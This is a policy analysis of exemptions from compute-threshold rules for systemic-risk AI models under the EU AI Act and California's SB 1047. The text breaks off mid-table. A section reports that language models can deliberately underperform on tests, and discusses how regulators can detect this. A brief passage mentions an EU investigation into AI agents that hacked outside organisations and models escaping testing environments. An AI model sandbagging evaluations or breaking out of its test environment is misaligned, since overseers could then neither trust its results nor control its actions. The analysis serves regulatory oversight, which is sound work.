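Epoch's evidence about the video models is indirect. Meta reported that its video generator, Movie Gen, took slightly less than 10^25 FLOP to train. Viewers preferred the videos from Sora and Veo 2, and OpenAI and Google had more compute available, so Epoch concluded that their models had probably used more.

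The provider of a video generator could argue that the model lacks high-impact capabilities. Veo 3, for example, cannot repair software or answer questions about growing a virus, so it falls far short of the most advanced models on most tasks. It would be harder to argue that a video generator is not a general-purpose model, because the Commission's guidelines treat the ability to turn text into video, combined with more than 10^23 FLOP of training compute, as a sign that a model is general-purpose.

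The Act doesn't specify whether a model must match the most advanced models overall or only those in its own medium. When the Commission designates models under Annex XIII, it considers the state of the art for each type of input and output. If it did the same for a rebuttal, it would compare Veo 3 with other video generators, and Veo 3 was one of the best when Google released it. Convincing fake video is also relevant to harmful manipulation, which the Code of Practice treats as a systemic risk. A video model's provider therefore has a good case that the model doesn't pose systemic risks from biological weapons or cyberattacks, but a much weaker case on manipulation.

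### What the public record contains

Providers of systemic-risk models have had to notify the Commission since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine them until 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office "received information" from providers during that year and held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with them. The Commission also says that most relevant providers have signed the Code and are following it. This suggests that the large developers accept the classification of their leading models, though a company that signs the Code can still contest a particular model's status.

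Article 52(6) requires the European Commission to ensure that a list of systemic-risk models is published and to keep it up to date, while protecting intellectual property, trade secrets and confidential business information. The article sets no date for the first list. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published a list, any provider's notification or rebuttal, or a decision on either.

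An AI provider could have filed an argument for leaving the class, and even received an answer, without the public knowing. The Act requires a list of the models in the class, but it does not require the Commission to publish these arguments or its answers to them. The Digital Markets Act does require the Commission to publish its gatekeeper decisions, so outsiders can count the platforms that escaped designation.

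Confidentiality is well justified before a model is released. If the Commission had named Larch, the hypothetical model from earlier sections, as soon as its developer notified in January, competitors would have learned about it four months before its release. Publishing compute estimates or forecast benchmark scores would also have given them early information. Confirming the status of a model already on sale seems less likely to reveal a trade secret.

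The Commission has been cautious even about less sensitive facts. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a spokesperson warned at a press briefing on 11 September that the Commission could restrict or recall AI models in extreme cases. It cites the German news site heise as reporting that the Commission would not comment on which model versions were available in the EU.

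Providers have not volunteered much either. In March, Bertuzzi (2026) reported that an AI Office official had complained that larger providers were hesitant to share information, including the summaries of training data that the Act requires them to publish. By early August, researchers at the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin had found 39 of these summaries and thought that 20 were missing (AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026)). Without an official list, the researchers also had to work out for themselves which models had systemic risk. They concluded that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol did, because of their size, technical advances and position among the leading models.

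Even a complete list would leave some doubt about whether a rebuttal had succeeded. If a model widely believed to be above 10^25 FLOP is missing from the list, the Commission may have accepted the provider's arguments. But the provider may also never have notified the Commission, outsiders may have overestimated the compute, or the Commission may have omitted the model to protect a secret. The Commission could remove the doubt by publishing a short notice whenever it accepts a rebuttal, leaving out the provider's technical evidence.

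If a provider challenged a rejection in court, its case would become public, because the General Court publishes a notice of each new action. The EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). This is the first prominent enforcement case under these rules, but it isn't about the exit. It raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment, and the answer could also help settle when the systemic-risk duties begin for a model not yet released.

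### Raising the threshold for everyone

The Commission could make most individual rebuttals unnecessary by raising the threshold. Article 51(3) lets it do this by delegated act, a measure that changes specified parts of a law without the full legislative process. The Commission first consults experts from the member states. The new threshold then takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, objects within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months. If a model fell below the new threshold, the Commission could keep it in the class only by making its own case under Annex XIII.

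Erben and colleagues propose a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, reviewed twice a year. They want to spare older models and let a regulator with limited staff concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced. At each review, the authority would look at how many models the threshold covered, how much recent models had improved, and how much less compute developers needed for the same results. Their study is one of six external reports by experts whom the Joint Research Centre (2025) brought together, and it does not represent the Commission's position.

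On Epoch's estimates, 23 of the 25 models with a compute figure would fall below the new threshold of 10^26, and only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 would remain above it. The other eight models have no figure and could fall on either side, so between 23 and 31 of the 33 would fall below it. All 33 date from before August 2025, and nobody has published a comparable count for newer models.

The new threshold might soon cover too many models as well. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (May 2025) projected that about 10 notable models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2026, about 30 (plausibly 10 to 80) by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by 2030. If the middle projection is right, 10^26 suited the aim of covering 10 to 20 models when Erben and colleagues proposed it, but will be too low by January 2027.

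The reviews of the threshold therefore matter as much as its level. Erben and colleagues also suggest tying the threshold to the largest known training run, for example by setting it at a tenth of that run's compute. With Grok 4 as the largest run, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP, half of what they recommend. If the largest runs kept growing fivefold a year, the threshold would have to rise about 2.2-fold at each half-yearly review. The rule would work only if the largest developers disclosed their compute, at least to the Commission.

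The argument about limited staff has some merit. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people shortly before enforcement began, about one for each model on Epoch's old list. But the Act makes providers evaluate their own models, and the AI Office can choose which ones to examine more closely. A threshold that is too low therefore burdens providers more than the regulator.

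The stronger objection to a higher threshold is that it could leave out dangerous models. Because algorithms improve, a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP today can do much more than one trained with the same compute in 2023. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that this would be a reason to lower the threshold if the aim were to cover every model with a given level of ability. They favour raising it because they want to identify the leading models, an aim that fits the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities.

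A threshold of 10^26 FLOP might not have covered Claude Opus 4, the model for which Anthropic strengthened its safeguards as a precaution. Epoch's central estimate of the model's compute is 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, but Epoch thinks the true figure is probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26. The threshold might also have missed OpenAI's o3, which outscored expert virologists and has no compute estimate.

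The Commission could then use its power to designate such models individually. Erben and colleagues rely on this power when they say the threshold does not have to be perfect. But in February, *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that an internal document listed the criteria for designating systemic-risk models among the rules the Commission had "de-prioritized" for the year. Annex XIII still applies, but providers and officials will have to work without more detailed criteria.

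The Commission does not appear to have raised the threshold either, although Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that experts and EU governments had urged an update. Under a less formal option, described in recommendations on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* page, the Commission would announce that it interprets the systemic-risk duties as covering only risks specific to the most capable models. Providers of older models would then have less to fear from enforcement, but their models would still be classified as posing systemic risk.

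## Do off-ramps invite strategic claims?

An off-ramp gives a company a reason to understate what its model can do, and that reason is much stronger if the company decides for itself whether the model qualifies. A regulator that reviews claims first can reject a false one before the company saves any money, while a company that certifies its own model starts saving at once and risks only a later penalty.

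### When a false claim pays

Suppose a company knows that its model belongs under the extra duties and is considering whether to claim otherwise. Five quantities matter:

- C, the compliance cost that a successful claim would save
- F, the cost of preparing and filing the claim
- p, the chance that the regulator accepts it
- d, the chance that somebody catches the falsehood
- S, the sanction if that happens

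If a regulator decides, the company saves money only when the regulator accepts the claim. A false claim therefore pays on average if

pC > F + dS.

If the developer certifies itself, nobody has to accept anything, so p drops out and a false claim pays if

C > F + dS.

This time, the hypothetical EU model Larch does match the most advanced models, and its provider knows this. The systemic-risk duties cost €500,000 a month, and Larch will stay on sale for 20 months after the Commission's decision, so C is €10 million. Filing costs €500,000. The provider expects a 20 percent chance of acceptance, a 30 percent chance of being caught and a fine of €15 million if caught.

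If the developer of Alder, the hypothetical Californian model, has the same figures in dollars, the sanction is $15 million. That is also the most the developer would have faced for a first violation under the June 2024 text of SB 1047.

| In millions | Larch: the regulator decides | Alder: the developer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Expected saving | 0.2 × 10 = 2 | 10 |
| Expected cost | 0.5 + 0.3 × 15 = 5 | 0.5 + 0.3 × 15 = 5 |
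| Average result of a false claim | Loss of 3 | Gain of 5 |
| Chance of being caught that removes the gain | 10 percent | 63 percent |

These figures are invented, and different ones could reverse the result. Larch's provider would make a net gain if it expected a 50 percent chance of acceptance and only a 20 percent chance of being caught. But all else equal, self-certification always makes a false claim more attractive, by (1 − p)C, which is 8 million here.

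In the EU, filing does not suspend the duties, so the savings begin only when the Commission accepts the arguments. If the Commission took ten months longer over Larch, C would fall to €5 million and the expected saving to €1 million. Slow decisions therefore discourage false claims, but they also reduce the reward for honest ones in the same proportion.

Alder's developer would have received relief immediately. Even if being caught also cost it the whole $10 million it had saved, the false claim would still be profitable, because its expected cost would be 0.5 + 0.3 × 25 = $8 million. The penalty of up to $45 million for a later violation would have been a better deterrent. At the maximum penalty, about a 21 percent chance of being caught would be enough to make the false claim unprofitable.

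The formula leaves out the threat of prosecution for perjury. An executive who has to sign the certificate may fear prison far more than the company fears a $15 million penalty, so the formula probably overstates the temptation to lie outright. It better describes the temptation to test carelessly and believe the results, because doing so is not perjury.

### Weak claims that are not false

A company can also make a strategic claim without saying anything untrue. Larch's provider could pick the benchmarks on which its model does worst, describe them accurately and argue that they are the ones that matter. If the Commission disagrees, it can reject the arguments but has no obvious reason to fine the provider. If S is zero, the claim is worth making whenever pC exceeds F. On the figures above, that requires a chance of acceptance above 5 percent.

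The Commission should expect more selective filings than fraudulent ones. A selective filing that fails does limited harm, since the provider remains under the duties during the review. But it takes up the time of a small evaluation staff, and a few selective filings might succeed. The Commission can make selective reporting harder by deciding in advance which benchmarks every provider must report.

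### Why companies with good arguments may stay silent

To claim the EU off-ramp, a company usually has to tell a regulator that its model is not among the best. A company that is raising money or selling subscriptions on the strength of its technology may not want to put that in writing, even when it is true.

If the provider of the original Larch, which really is unremarkable, has a 70 percent chance of acceptance, filing is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.5 = €6.5 million on average. A provider that expects €100 million in profit from Larch would do better not to file if filing reduced that profit by more than 6.5 percent.

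The filing is confidential, so customers would not normally read it. But once the Commission publishes its list of systemic-risk models, customers could conclude that an unlisted model is second-rate. Being listed may even become a selling point, since the class is supposed to contain the most advanced models.

Admitting that a model is ordinary hurts a company that advertises it as a flagship much more than one that competes on price. This is partly useful, because companies whose models belong in the regulated class have the most to lose by claiming that they don't. But it may also deter companies with ambitious marketing from seeking an exemption even when they have a good case. Meta launched Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 as a rival to the best closed models, so a filing that described it as unexceptional would have been awkward.

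Reputation does not always deter companies from playing down their products, however. Apple argued under the Digital Markets Act that Apple Maps was not an important gateway, and the Commission publicly announced that it agreed. Companies seem willing to make such claims when doing so removes a burden they dislike enough.

The Commission can easily check the arguments in a provider's filing against its launch announcement. A company that published one set of benchmark scores for customers and sent the Commission a lower set would have to explain the difference. The Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) take a similar approach. According to William Fry's *EU publishes draft guidelines on classification of high risk AI systems*, a disclaimer that excludes high-risk uses is not enough on its own if the provider's marketing promotes those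 uses.

### Deliberately poor test results

Researchers have found that language models can deliberately underperform in tests, so a low score does not always reflect what a model can do. In their proposal for a capability score, Hobbhahn and colleagues consider two ways a provider might exploit this. It could make the model less capable, either generally or on whichever benchmark would lower the total score most. Or it could leave the model unchanged and test it badly, which they call strategic underelicitation.

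Under their rule, the regulator's result takes precedence if it is better than the provider's and was obtained with the methods the provider reported. This makes underelicitation a poor strategy wherever the regulator is likely to repeat the test. The rule lowers p, because the Commission would base its decision on its own result, and raises d, because a large unexplained gap between the two results invites further questions.

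The rule does not cover a provider that openly describes a weak method, since the regulator would get the same weak result by following the description. Hobbhahn and colleagues address this for question-and-answer benchmarks by specifying the procedure in detail, including the number of runs, but they concede that underelicitation is easier in tests where a model works with tools.

Repeating a test also does not expose a model whose developer trained it to fail, because the regulator would run the same questions and see the same failures. Hobbhahn and colleagues would forbid providers to train on the test questions, whether to raise or lower scores, and they expect statistical analysis or whistleblowers to reveal violations. They also suggest that the regulator keep hidden test sets.

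Suppose a model scores 64 percent on the public questions of a benchmark and 70 percent on 1,000 unpublished questions of the same difficulty. The standard error of the second score is about 1.5 points, so the gap is roughly four times what chance would normally produce. The provider would need to explain the gap, though the explanation might be innocent.

A hidden test would not catch a provider that had weakened its model across a whole subject, because the model would fail the unpublished questions too. The researchers rely on reputation to deter this, since customers would see a worse product. That works only if the provider sells the version it submitted. If it restored the missing ability with further training after the Commission accepted its claim, customers would never notice the weakness. The provider would have to notify the Commission of such a change, but one willing to cheat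 on the test might not. The Commission would therefore need to test the version on sale as well as the one submitted.

The researchers' three-step screen would make cheating easier. Birch, the invented model that scores 1.16 against an illustrative line of 0.99, gets 70 percent on MMLU-Pro, the general-knowledge benchmark used in the first step. If its provider deliberately lowered that result to 64 percent, testing would stop there and Birch would leave the class. On the full score, the same drop would lower Birch only to about 1.01, still above the line. The screen saves honest providers money, but a regulator could sensibly require the full set of tests from any provider that wants its model out of the class.

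### How the Commission can check a claim

Under Article 91, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the Commission can start by requesting a provider's technical documentation and any additional information it needs to assess compliance with the Act. For Larch, it could ask for complete test outputs, the settings used in each run and the results of tests the provider chose not to submit. A provider's lawyers may reply for it, but the provider remains responsible if their answer is misleading.

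If documents are not enough, the AI Office can test the model. The European Commission's *Article 92* page gives two purposes for which it may do so, after consulting the board of member-state representatives:

- to assess whether a provider is complying with its obligations, when information requested under Article 91 is insufficient
- to investigate systemic risks of models in the systemic-risk class

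The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, sets out the access that the Commission can request to evaluate a model. The access must suit the aims of the evaluation, but it can be as deep as the access that the provider gives its own employees. It can include the model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it. The provider may not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation.

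Evaluators with access to the weights can check strategic claims by doing more than repeating the provider's tests. They can fine-tune the model to see whether a supposedly missing ability returns with little effort. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging of the tests, as far as necessary to protect the evaluation. Without that power, a provider could read the hidden questions in its logs and train the next version on them.

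The Commission can appoint outside experts for this work. It must consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider, and whether they have had a contract with any provider in at least the previous 12 months. The provider may object to an expert on grounds such as a lack of independence. Many of the best evaluators have worked for the large developers, so the Commission may have trouble finding experts who are both skilled and clearly independent.

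### Do these powers reach a contested model?

The Commission's ability to check a provider's claims depends on when it wants to check them. Before training, there is no finished model to test. The Commission can ask for the small-scale experiments behind a provider's forecast, since the provider's duty to notify is part of the Act. It would find it harder to demand access to the small trial models, because Article 92 refers only to the model "concerned".

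Once training passes 10^25 FLOP, the Commission regards the model as having systemic risk even while it considers the provider's arguments. On that view, the AI Office can rely on both purposes in Article 92. The provider might reply that the model's status is still in dispute, and that under the Act a model "shall be considered" to have systemic risk only when the Commission rejects the arguments. That reply is weak, because a presumption that had no effect until the Commission confirmed it would hardly be a presumption. Even if a court accepted the provider's reading, the Commission could still check compliance with the provider's other obligations.

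The powers are weakest after the Commission accepts a claim, which is when a false claim has succeeded. The model is no longer in the systemic-risk class, so the AI Office cannot investigate it for systemic risks. The Office can still assess compliance, but the provider could argue that it no longer has any systemic-risk duties. The Commission would answer that it needs to know whether the provider has met its duty to report changed facts or incorrect information. That argument is reasonable but less secure than an express power to test models that have left the class. Article 92 also does not mention testing a model to decide whether to designate it.

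The burden of proof gives the Commission a simpler way to get access to a model. A provider must demonstrate that its model does not belong in the class, so the Commission can tell Larch's provider that it won't be convinced until its experts have tested the model. The provider could refuse, but its claim would then probably fail. Before accepting the provider's arguments, the Commission could also ask it to agree to later tests. The Commission should do both before it decides, while the provider still needs a favourable decision.

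### Fines for misleading information

Under Article 101, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the Commission may fine a provider that intentionally or negligently supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The maximum is €15 million for companies with turnover below €500 million and 3 percent of turnover for larger ones. For a company with €5 billion in turnover, the maximum is €150 million. A 1 percent chance of paying that much would cancel the gain from the false claim about Larch. Actual fines would often be much lower, because the Commission must consider the gravity and duration of the infringement and keep the fine proportionate.

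The word "negligently" extends the deterrent to careless testing. A provider could be fined if its testing software marked correct answers as wrong and a competent developer would have noticed the error.

It is less clear whether Article 101 covers arguments that a provider volunteers with its notification. The article lists misleading information in the same point as failures to answer a request under Article 91, so a provider could argue that the fine applies only to replies. The Commission has a fairly good counterargument from the text. In the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, lawmakers added separate fines for misleading information about certain AI systems and limited them to information supplied "in reply to a request", words that Article 101 does not contain. The comparison is not conclusive, because lawmakers wrote the two provisions two years apart.

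The Commission can avoid the dispute by sending the provider a short request under Article 91 after receiving the arguments about Larch. The request could ask the provider to confirm the main facts and supply the underlying data. If the provider repeats a false statement in its reply, the fine clearly applies.

The Commission has five years to impose a fine. For continuing conduct, the period starts only when the conduct ends. Steps such as a request for information restart the period, normally up to a limit of ten years. If Larch's provider files misleading scores on 22 January 2027, the Commission can fine it until at least January 2032, probably long after the model has left the market. An employee who changes jobs in 2029 could still provide the evidence. The five-year period makes d larger than it would be if the Commission had to find the problem during its first review.

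The European Commission can also act before opening formal proceedings. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the provider appears to have broken the law, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping the model off the market. For a company with a successful product, this could be far more expensive than a fine.

### Self-declared exemptions for food additives

The United States has a much older exemption that companies can grant themselves. Since 1958, a new food additive has needed approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) unless qualified experts generally recognise it as safe for its intended use. A company may decide that its own substance is "generally recognized as safe" without telling the FDA.

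*Conflicts of Interest in Approvals of Additives to Food Determined to Be Generally Recognized as Safe* (Neltner et al., 2013) examined who made 451 safety determinations that companies voluntarily sent to the FDA between 1997 and 2012. Employees of the manufacturer made 22.4 percent of them, and employees of consulting firms chosen by the manufacturer made 13.3 percent. Expert panels chosen by the manufacturer or its consultants made the remaining 64.3 percent, and none came from a standing panel chosen by an independent third party.

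These figures show a conflict of interest, but not that the decisions were wrong, and many of the substances may be safe. The sample also includes only companies that chose to notify the FDA, and these companies are probably more careful than the rest. In *Generally Recognized as Secret* (2014), the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, identified 275 chemicals from 56 companies that appeared to be marketed based on undisclosed safety determinations.

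The case of tara flour shows how slowly such a system can respond. In 2022, nearly 400 people reported falling ill after eating a lentil product that contained the flour, which is made from the seeds of a South American tree. About two years later, in May 2024, the FDA concluded that there was too little evidence to treat the flour as generally recognized as safe. It did not prove that the flour had caused the illnesses.

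In the incentive model, the food exemption's main problem is that d is very low, because the FDA often doesn't know that a company has claimed the exemption. SB 1047 would have avoided this by requiring every developer that used the limited duty exemption to send a certificate to the state. But as with the food exemption, each developer could have chosen its own testers, and no official would have had to approve the testers' conclusion. An EU provider may also choose its own testers, but the Commission sees every claim and can reject it.

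The comparison has limits. There are thousands of food ingredients and few models above 10^26 operations, so California could have examined each certificate much more closely than the FDA could examine each ingredient. But a dangerous model might do far more damage than a dangerous ingredient before anybody noticed the mistake.

### The AI Act's exemption for high-risk systems

The AI Act contains a self-declared exemption of its own, for AI systems used in sensitive areas such as recruitment and education. Annex III lists uses that normally make a system high-risk. Under Article 6(3), reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 6* page, a provider may decide that its system does not pose a significant risk because it does one of the following:

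- performs a narrow procedural task
- improves the result of something a person has already done
- detects patterns in earlier decisions without replacing or influencing human assessment, unless a person properly reviews the result
- prepares for an assessment that falls under one of the listed uses

A system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption. A provider that claims the exemption must document its reasoning before it puts the system on the market, and register the system in an EU database.

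Before the AI Act became law, campaigners worried that its exemption would invite strategic claims. The consumer organisation BEUC and 117 other groups objected in *EU legislators must close dangerous loophole in AI Act* (September 2023) that a company could decide whether the law applied to it. Lawmakers kept the exemption but let national authorities re-examine a provider's decision. According to the European Commission's *Article 80* page, authorities can reclassify a system as high-risk, order its provider to comply, and fine providers that do not.

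The Commission then proposed, as part of the Digital Omnibus, to stop requiring exempt providers to register. This was meant to cut costs, but the saving was small. According to epicenter.works' *A call to EU legislators*, a letter from 52 organisations and eight individuals, the Commission estimated that registration took no more than two and a half hours and cost €100 per company. The letter warned that authorities would not know how many companies had exempted themselves, and that companies that followed the rules would lose business to competitors that avoided them.

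Two EU data protection bodies, the EDPB and EDPS (2026), also opposed the change in January. They said it would create an "undesirable incentive for providers to unduly claim exemptions" to avoid public scrutiny. The incentive model supports their objection. Removing registration reduces F by only €100, but it could reduce d a great deal, because an authority cannot easily investigate a claim it has never seen. With a fine of €1 million, a dishonest provider would gain as much from a fall in d of one hundredth of a percentage point as from the €100 saving.

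The Council and the Parliament restored the registration duty, as Mondaq reported during the negotiations. Recital 22 of the final *Digital Omnibus on AI* calls registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". But lawmakers removed two entries from the form that were in the original wording, reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex II*: a short summary of the grounds for the exemption and a list of the member states where the system was available. Providers must still name the condition on which they rely, as the European Commission's *Annex VIII* page shows.

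Without the summary, a reader of the database can see that a company claims its recruitment software performs a "narrow procedural task", but not why. A national authority can still demand the full assessment, but Article 6 gives no such right to a rejected job applicant or a competitor. The missing list of countries also makes it harder to check one of the letter's concerns, that companies might claim thousands of exemptions in one member state and only a handful in another.

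The exemption process for general-purpose models is less transparent than this database but harder to abuse, because a provider gains nothing until the Commission accepts its arguments.

Nobody yet knows how often companies will misuse Article 6(3). The Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for systems listed in Annex III until 2 December 2027. After that date, the database should make it possible to count self-declared exemptions, and national authorities can begin checking how many were justified.

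## Should a compute threshold have an off-ramp at all?

An off-ramp is worth having if the money it saves on harmless models outweighs the danger from the models it exempts by mistake. Some critics doubt that anyone can tell harmless models from dangerous ones, and others don't trust developers to make that judgment. Still others would avoid the problem by raising the threshold, or by keeping the duties so light that few companies would want to escape them.

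### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler argue that the cruder a measure is, the less burdensome and easier to reverse its consequences should be. Compute is a crude measure of risk, so crossing a threshold should mainly oblige a company to notify the regulator, test its model and assess the risks. They accept a few precautions before the results are in, such as protecting the model's weights against theft, as long as the company can drop them if they prove unnecessary. The choice of lasting safeguards should depend on better evidence about the model itself.

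Heim and Koessler point to a similar sequence in the US Environmental Protection Agency's ecological risk assessments. The agency first checks whether the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level and makes a thorough assessment only if it does. Exceeding the level is a reason to investigate, and there is little point in investigating if the result can never be an exemption. Heim and Koessler therefore endorse the exit in Article 52(2) of the AI Act. They also thought that companies covered by President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, should be able to relax their security once they had shown that a model was safe enough.

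An exit also lets legislators act early and correct some of their mistakes later. This helps with a dilemma described in the International AI Safety Report, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted in an analysis of California's SB 53. Measures based on limited evidence may turn out to be unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared.

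Using compute as a first filter still has support. *Beyond Training* (September 2026) keeps it as a "useful pre-screen", although it objects that the thresholds ignore the compute a model uses after training.

Heim and Koessler argue for an exit, but they also warn that it is difficult to prove that a model lacks a capability, and that regulators may not have the expertise to check a company's tests. If the tests are this unreliable, passing them is weak grounds for an exemption. Still, this is a reason to require strong evidence for exemptions rather than rule them out, since compute alone is an even worse guide to whether a particular model is dangerous.

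Heim and Koessler's reasoning supports an exit after training much better than one before it. They have in mind a company that evaluates its model, finds no systemic risk and then stops. Under Article 52, however, a company usually has to make its case before there is a model to evaluate.

The off-ramp may also matter less in practice than on paper. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) predicted that the EU threshold would play a bigger role than the word "presumption" suggests, because it is the only part of the classification rules that gives companies a cutoff. No rebuttal has been made public so far, which fits that prediction, though confidentiality could explain it equally well.

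### The case for SB 1047's exemption

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who broadly supported SB 1047, thought the limited duty exemption would play a large part in targeting the bill at the right models. In 2024 he expected exemptions to be common because the first models above 10^26 operations would probably lack hazardous capabilities. He thought perhaps three leading companies would have to test their models thoroughly, while everyone else could point to a stronger model that was already exempt and train without the extra duties.

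When legislators removed the exemption, Greenblatt wrote that the change would probably make compliance notably more expensive without, as far as he could tell, making anyone safer. A company could still argue that its model was too weak to cause serious harm, but it would have to meet the bill's duties in the meantime. Companies behind the leaders would lose the most, because they could no longer settle that question before training. He became less certain about the bill but still thought it would probably do more good than harm.

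In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also praised the exemption. He thought it dealt very well with false positives, which are harmless models that the threshold covers by mistake.

Greenblatt's safety claim is the weak point in the argument because it holds only if developers hardly ever exempt a dangerous model. The exemption lifted the security and shutdown duties, which matter most when a developer has misjudged its model.

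His arrangement also meant that if the first company's tests missed a hazardous capability, its exemption and every exemption based on a comparison with its model would be in doubt. Greenblatt himself asked what would happen to the second developer if a court overturned the first one's exemption.

The savings might also have been smaller than he expected. Anthropic could not clearly rule out dangerous capabilities in Claude Opus 4, whose estimated training compute was close to 10^26 FLOP. Leading developers would therefore have had trouble claiming the exemption almost as soon as their models crossed the bill's threshold, and other companies would have had few strong exempt models to point to. A company with an ordinary model could still have tested it after training, and Greenblatt's complaint about cost remains fair for that company.

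### Can anyone honestly certify that a model is harmless?

Business groups, by contrast, argued that the exemption was too hard to claim. In April 2024 the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2024) objected that developers had to sign under penalty of perjury although the certainty required was "impracticable if not impossible to obtain". In *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, the technology industry group Chamber of Progress called it an "impossible task" to imagine every harm that any user of any app built on the model might cause. It added that perjury in California carries up to four years in prison.

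Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) responds to a similar complaint by researchers at Caltech. By the time the researchers wrote, the bill required only "reasonable assurance", and an honest mistake would not have been perjury. CalChamber's complaint was somewhat stronger in April, when the bill still had its stricter original wording.

Neither group's objection is a reason to abandon having an exemption, because no developer had to claim it. If none could honestly sign the certificate, all of them would have had to meet the full duties, as they did under the bill's text once the exemption was removed. Companies that thought those duties excessive had good reason to want an exemption that was easier to get.

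The objection does expose a danger, however, because if the standard is so demanding that careful developers refuse to sign, those who do sign will tend to be careless. A regulator can reduce this problem by specifying which tests are sufficient, so that a careful company knows when it has done enough. The problem is also smaller in the EU, where a provider can argue that its model is less capable than the leading models, which is much easier to show than that it is harmless.

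### Should developers judge their own models?

The Future of Life Institute's complaint about companies grading their own homework has outlasted the exemption. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, used the same phrase in August 2024 to defend the whole bill, according to IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation makes a related criticism of SB 53, which holds companies to their own commitments but, in the group's view, lacks verification.

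Some developers now accept part of this criticism. In *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, Constantin (2026) reported in September that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted third-party evaluators, and noted that Europe had already put much of his proposal into law in August 2025.

This is a strong objection to self-certification, but a regulator or an independent evaluator could decide on exits instead. Even with SB 1047's exemption removed, developers would still have assessed the risks of their own models. The change reduced what a company could gain from a generous assessment, which is useful but does not make the assessment more accurate.

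An independent evaluator has less reason than the developer to miss a dangerous capability on purpose, but it depends on the same imperfect tests. It may also know less about how to get the best performance out of the model.

### Raising the threshold instead

In 2025, an industry paper in the German parliament's lobby register, *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, called the EU's existing threshold too blunt and recommended raising it to 10^26 FLOP before the duties began that August. Erben and colleagues recommended the same figure. Heim and Koessler's reasoning partly supports a higher threshold. They generally oppose using compute to determine a company's final safeguards, but would make an exception if the threshold were high enough to affect only a few companies with ample resources.

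A higher threshold is easy to apply, and no company has to argue about its own model. But it releases every model below the new line without anyone looking at the evidence. *Beyond Training* lists four ways to obtain leading capabilities with less training compute than the thresholds assume: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using more compute when the model answers. A higher threshold will miss more of the models built in these ways.

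SB 1047's $100 million cost condition had a similar effect. Mowshowitz thought it would do little for most companies, because a company near that level would usually be behind another with a larger model and could have claimed the exemption anyway. But the exemption would at least have required the company to make a case for each model.

The industry paper also proposed an optional route based on capabilities, alongside the higher threshold. A modified version of a systemic-risk model would qualify if it scored no higher than the original in a majority of relevant benchmark categories. The paper objected to a draft of the EU's Code of Practice that required this on every benchmark. The objection is reasonable up to a point, since random variation alone can raise one score out of twelve. But under a majority rule, a model could become much better at software engineering and still qualify because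 it scored no higher in most other categories. The final Code's rule for "similarly safe" models is safer because it excuses only minor increases.

### Lighter duties for everyone

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) defended its version of SB 1047 by calling the requirements "not onerous". It described basic risk assessments as the bare minimum that Californians should expect. If that was right, a company with a harmless model would have lost little without an exemption.

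After the veto, Governor Newsom convened a working group. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the group produced, recommended duties that match the risk and that companies have the resources to meet. It warned that thresholds tend to be based on measurable quantities, even when the underlying risk can't be measured. SB 53 followed, with lighter publishing and reporting duties.

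Light duties impose little burden when they are applied to a harmless model by mistake, but they may not do enough about a dangerous one. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes matching oversight to risk to avoid slowing low-risk training runs unnecessarily. By the same principle, high-risk models need more than the minimum that every company can easily afford.

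### Comparing the costs of error

Suppose there are 40 models above a threshold. Thirty are harmless and ten are dangerous, and the duties cost €5 million per model. An exit frees 60 percent of the harmless models, which is 18, and saves their providers 18 × 5 = €90 million. It also wrongly frees 5 percent of the dangerous models, so on average it releases half a dangerous model. The exit breaks even when

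0.5 × H = 90, so H = €180 million,

where H is the added expected harm from each wrongly freed model. This is the harm to be expected without the duties, minus the harm to be expected with them. If H is below €180 million, the exit is worth having.

Quite small reductions in the chance of a disaster can make H that large if the disaster is costly enough. If the duties prevent an accident that would cost €500 million, H reaches €180 million only when they lower its probability by 36 percentage points. For a disaster costing €10 billion, 1.8 points are enough, and for a pandemic costing €1 trillion, 0.018 points are. People who mainly worry about pandemics will therefore reject an exit that looks generous to those who mainly worry about damaged infrastructure, even if they agree on every other number.

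| Change to the example | Saving | Dangerous models freed, on average | Break-even harm per freed model |
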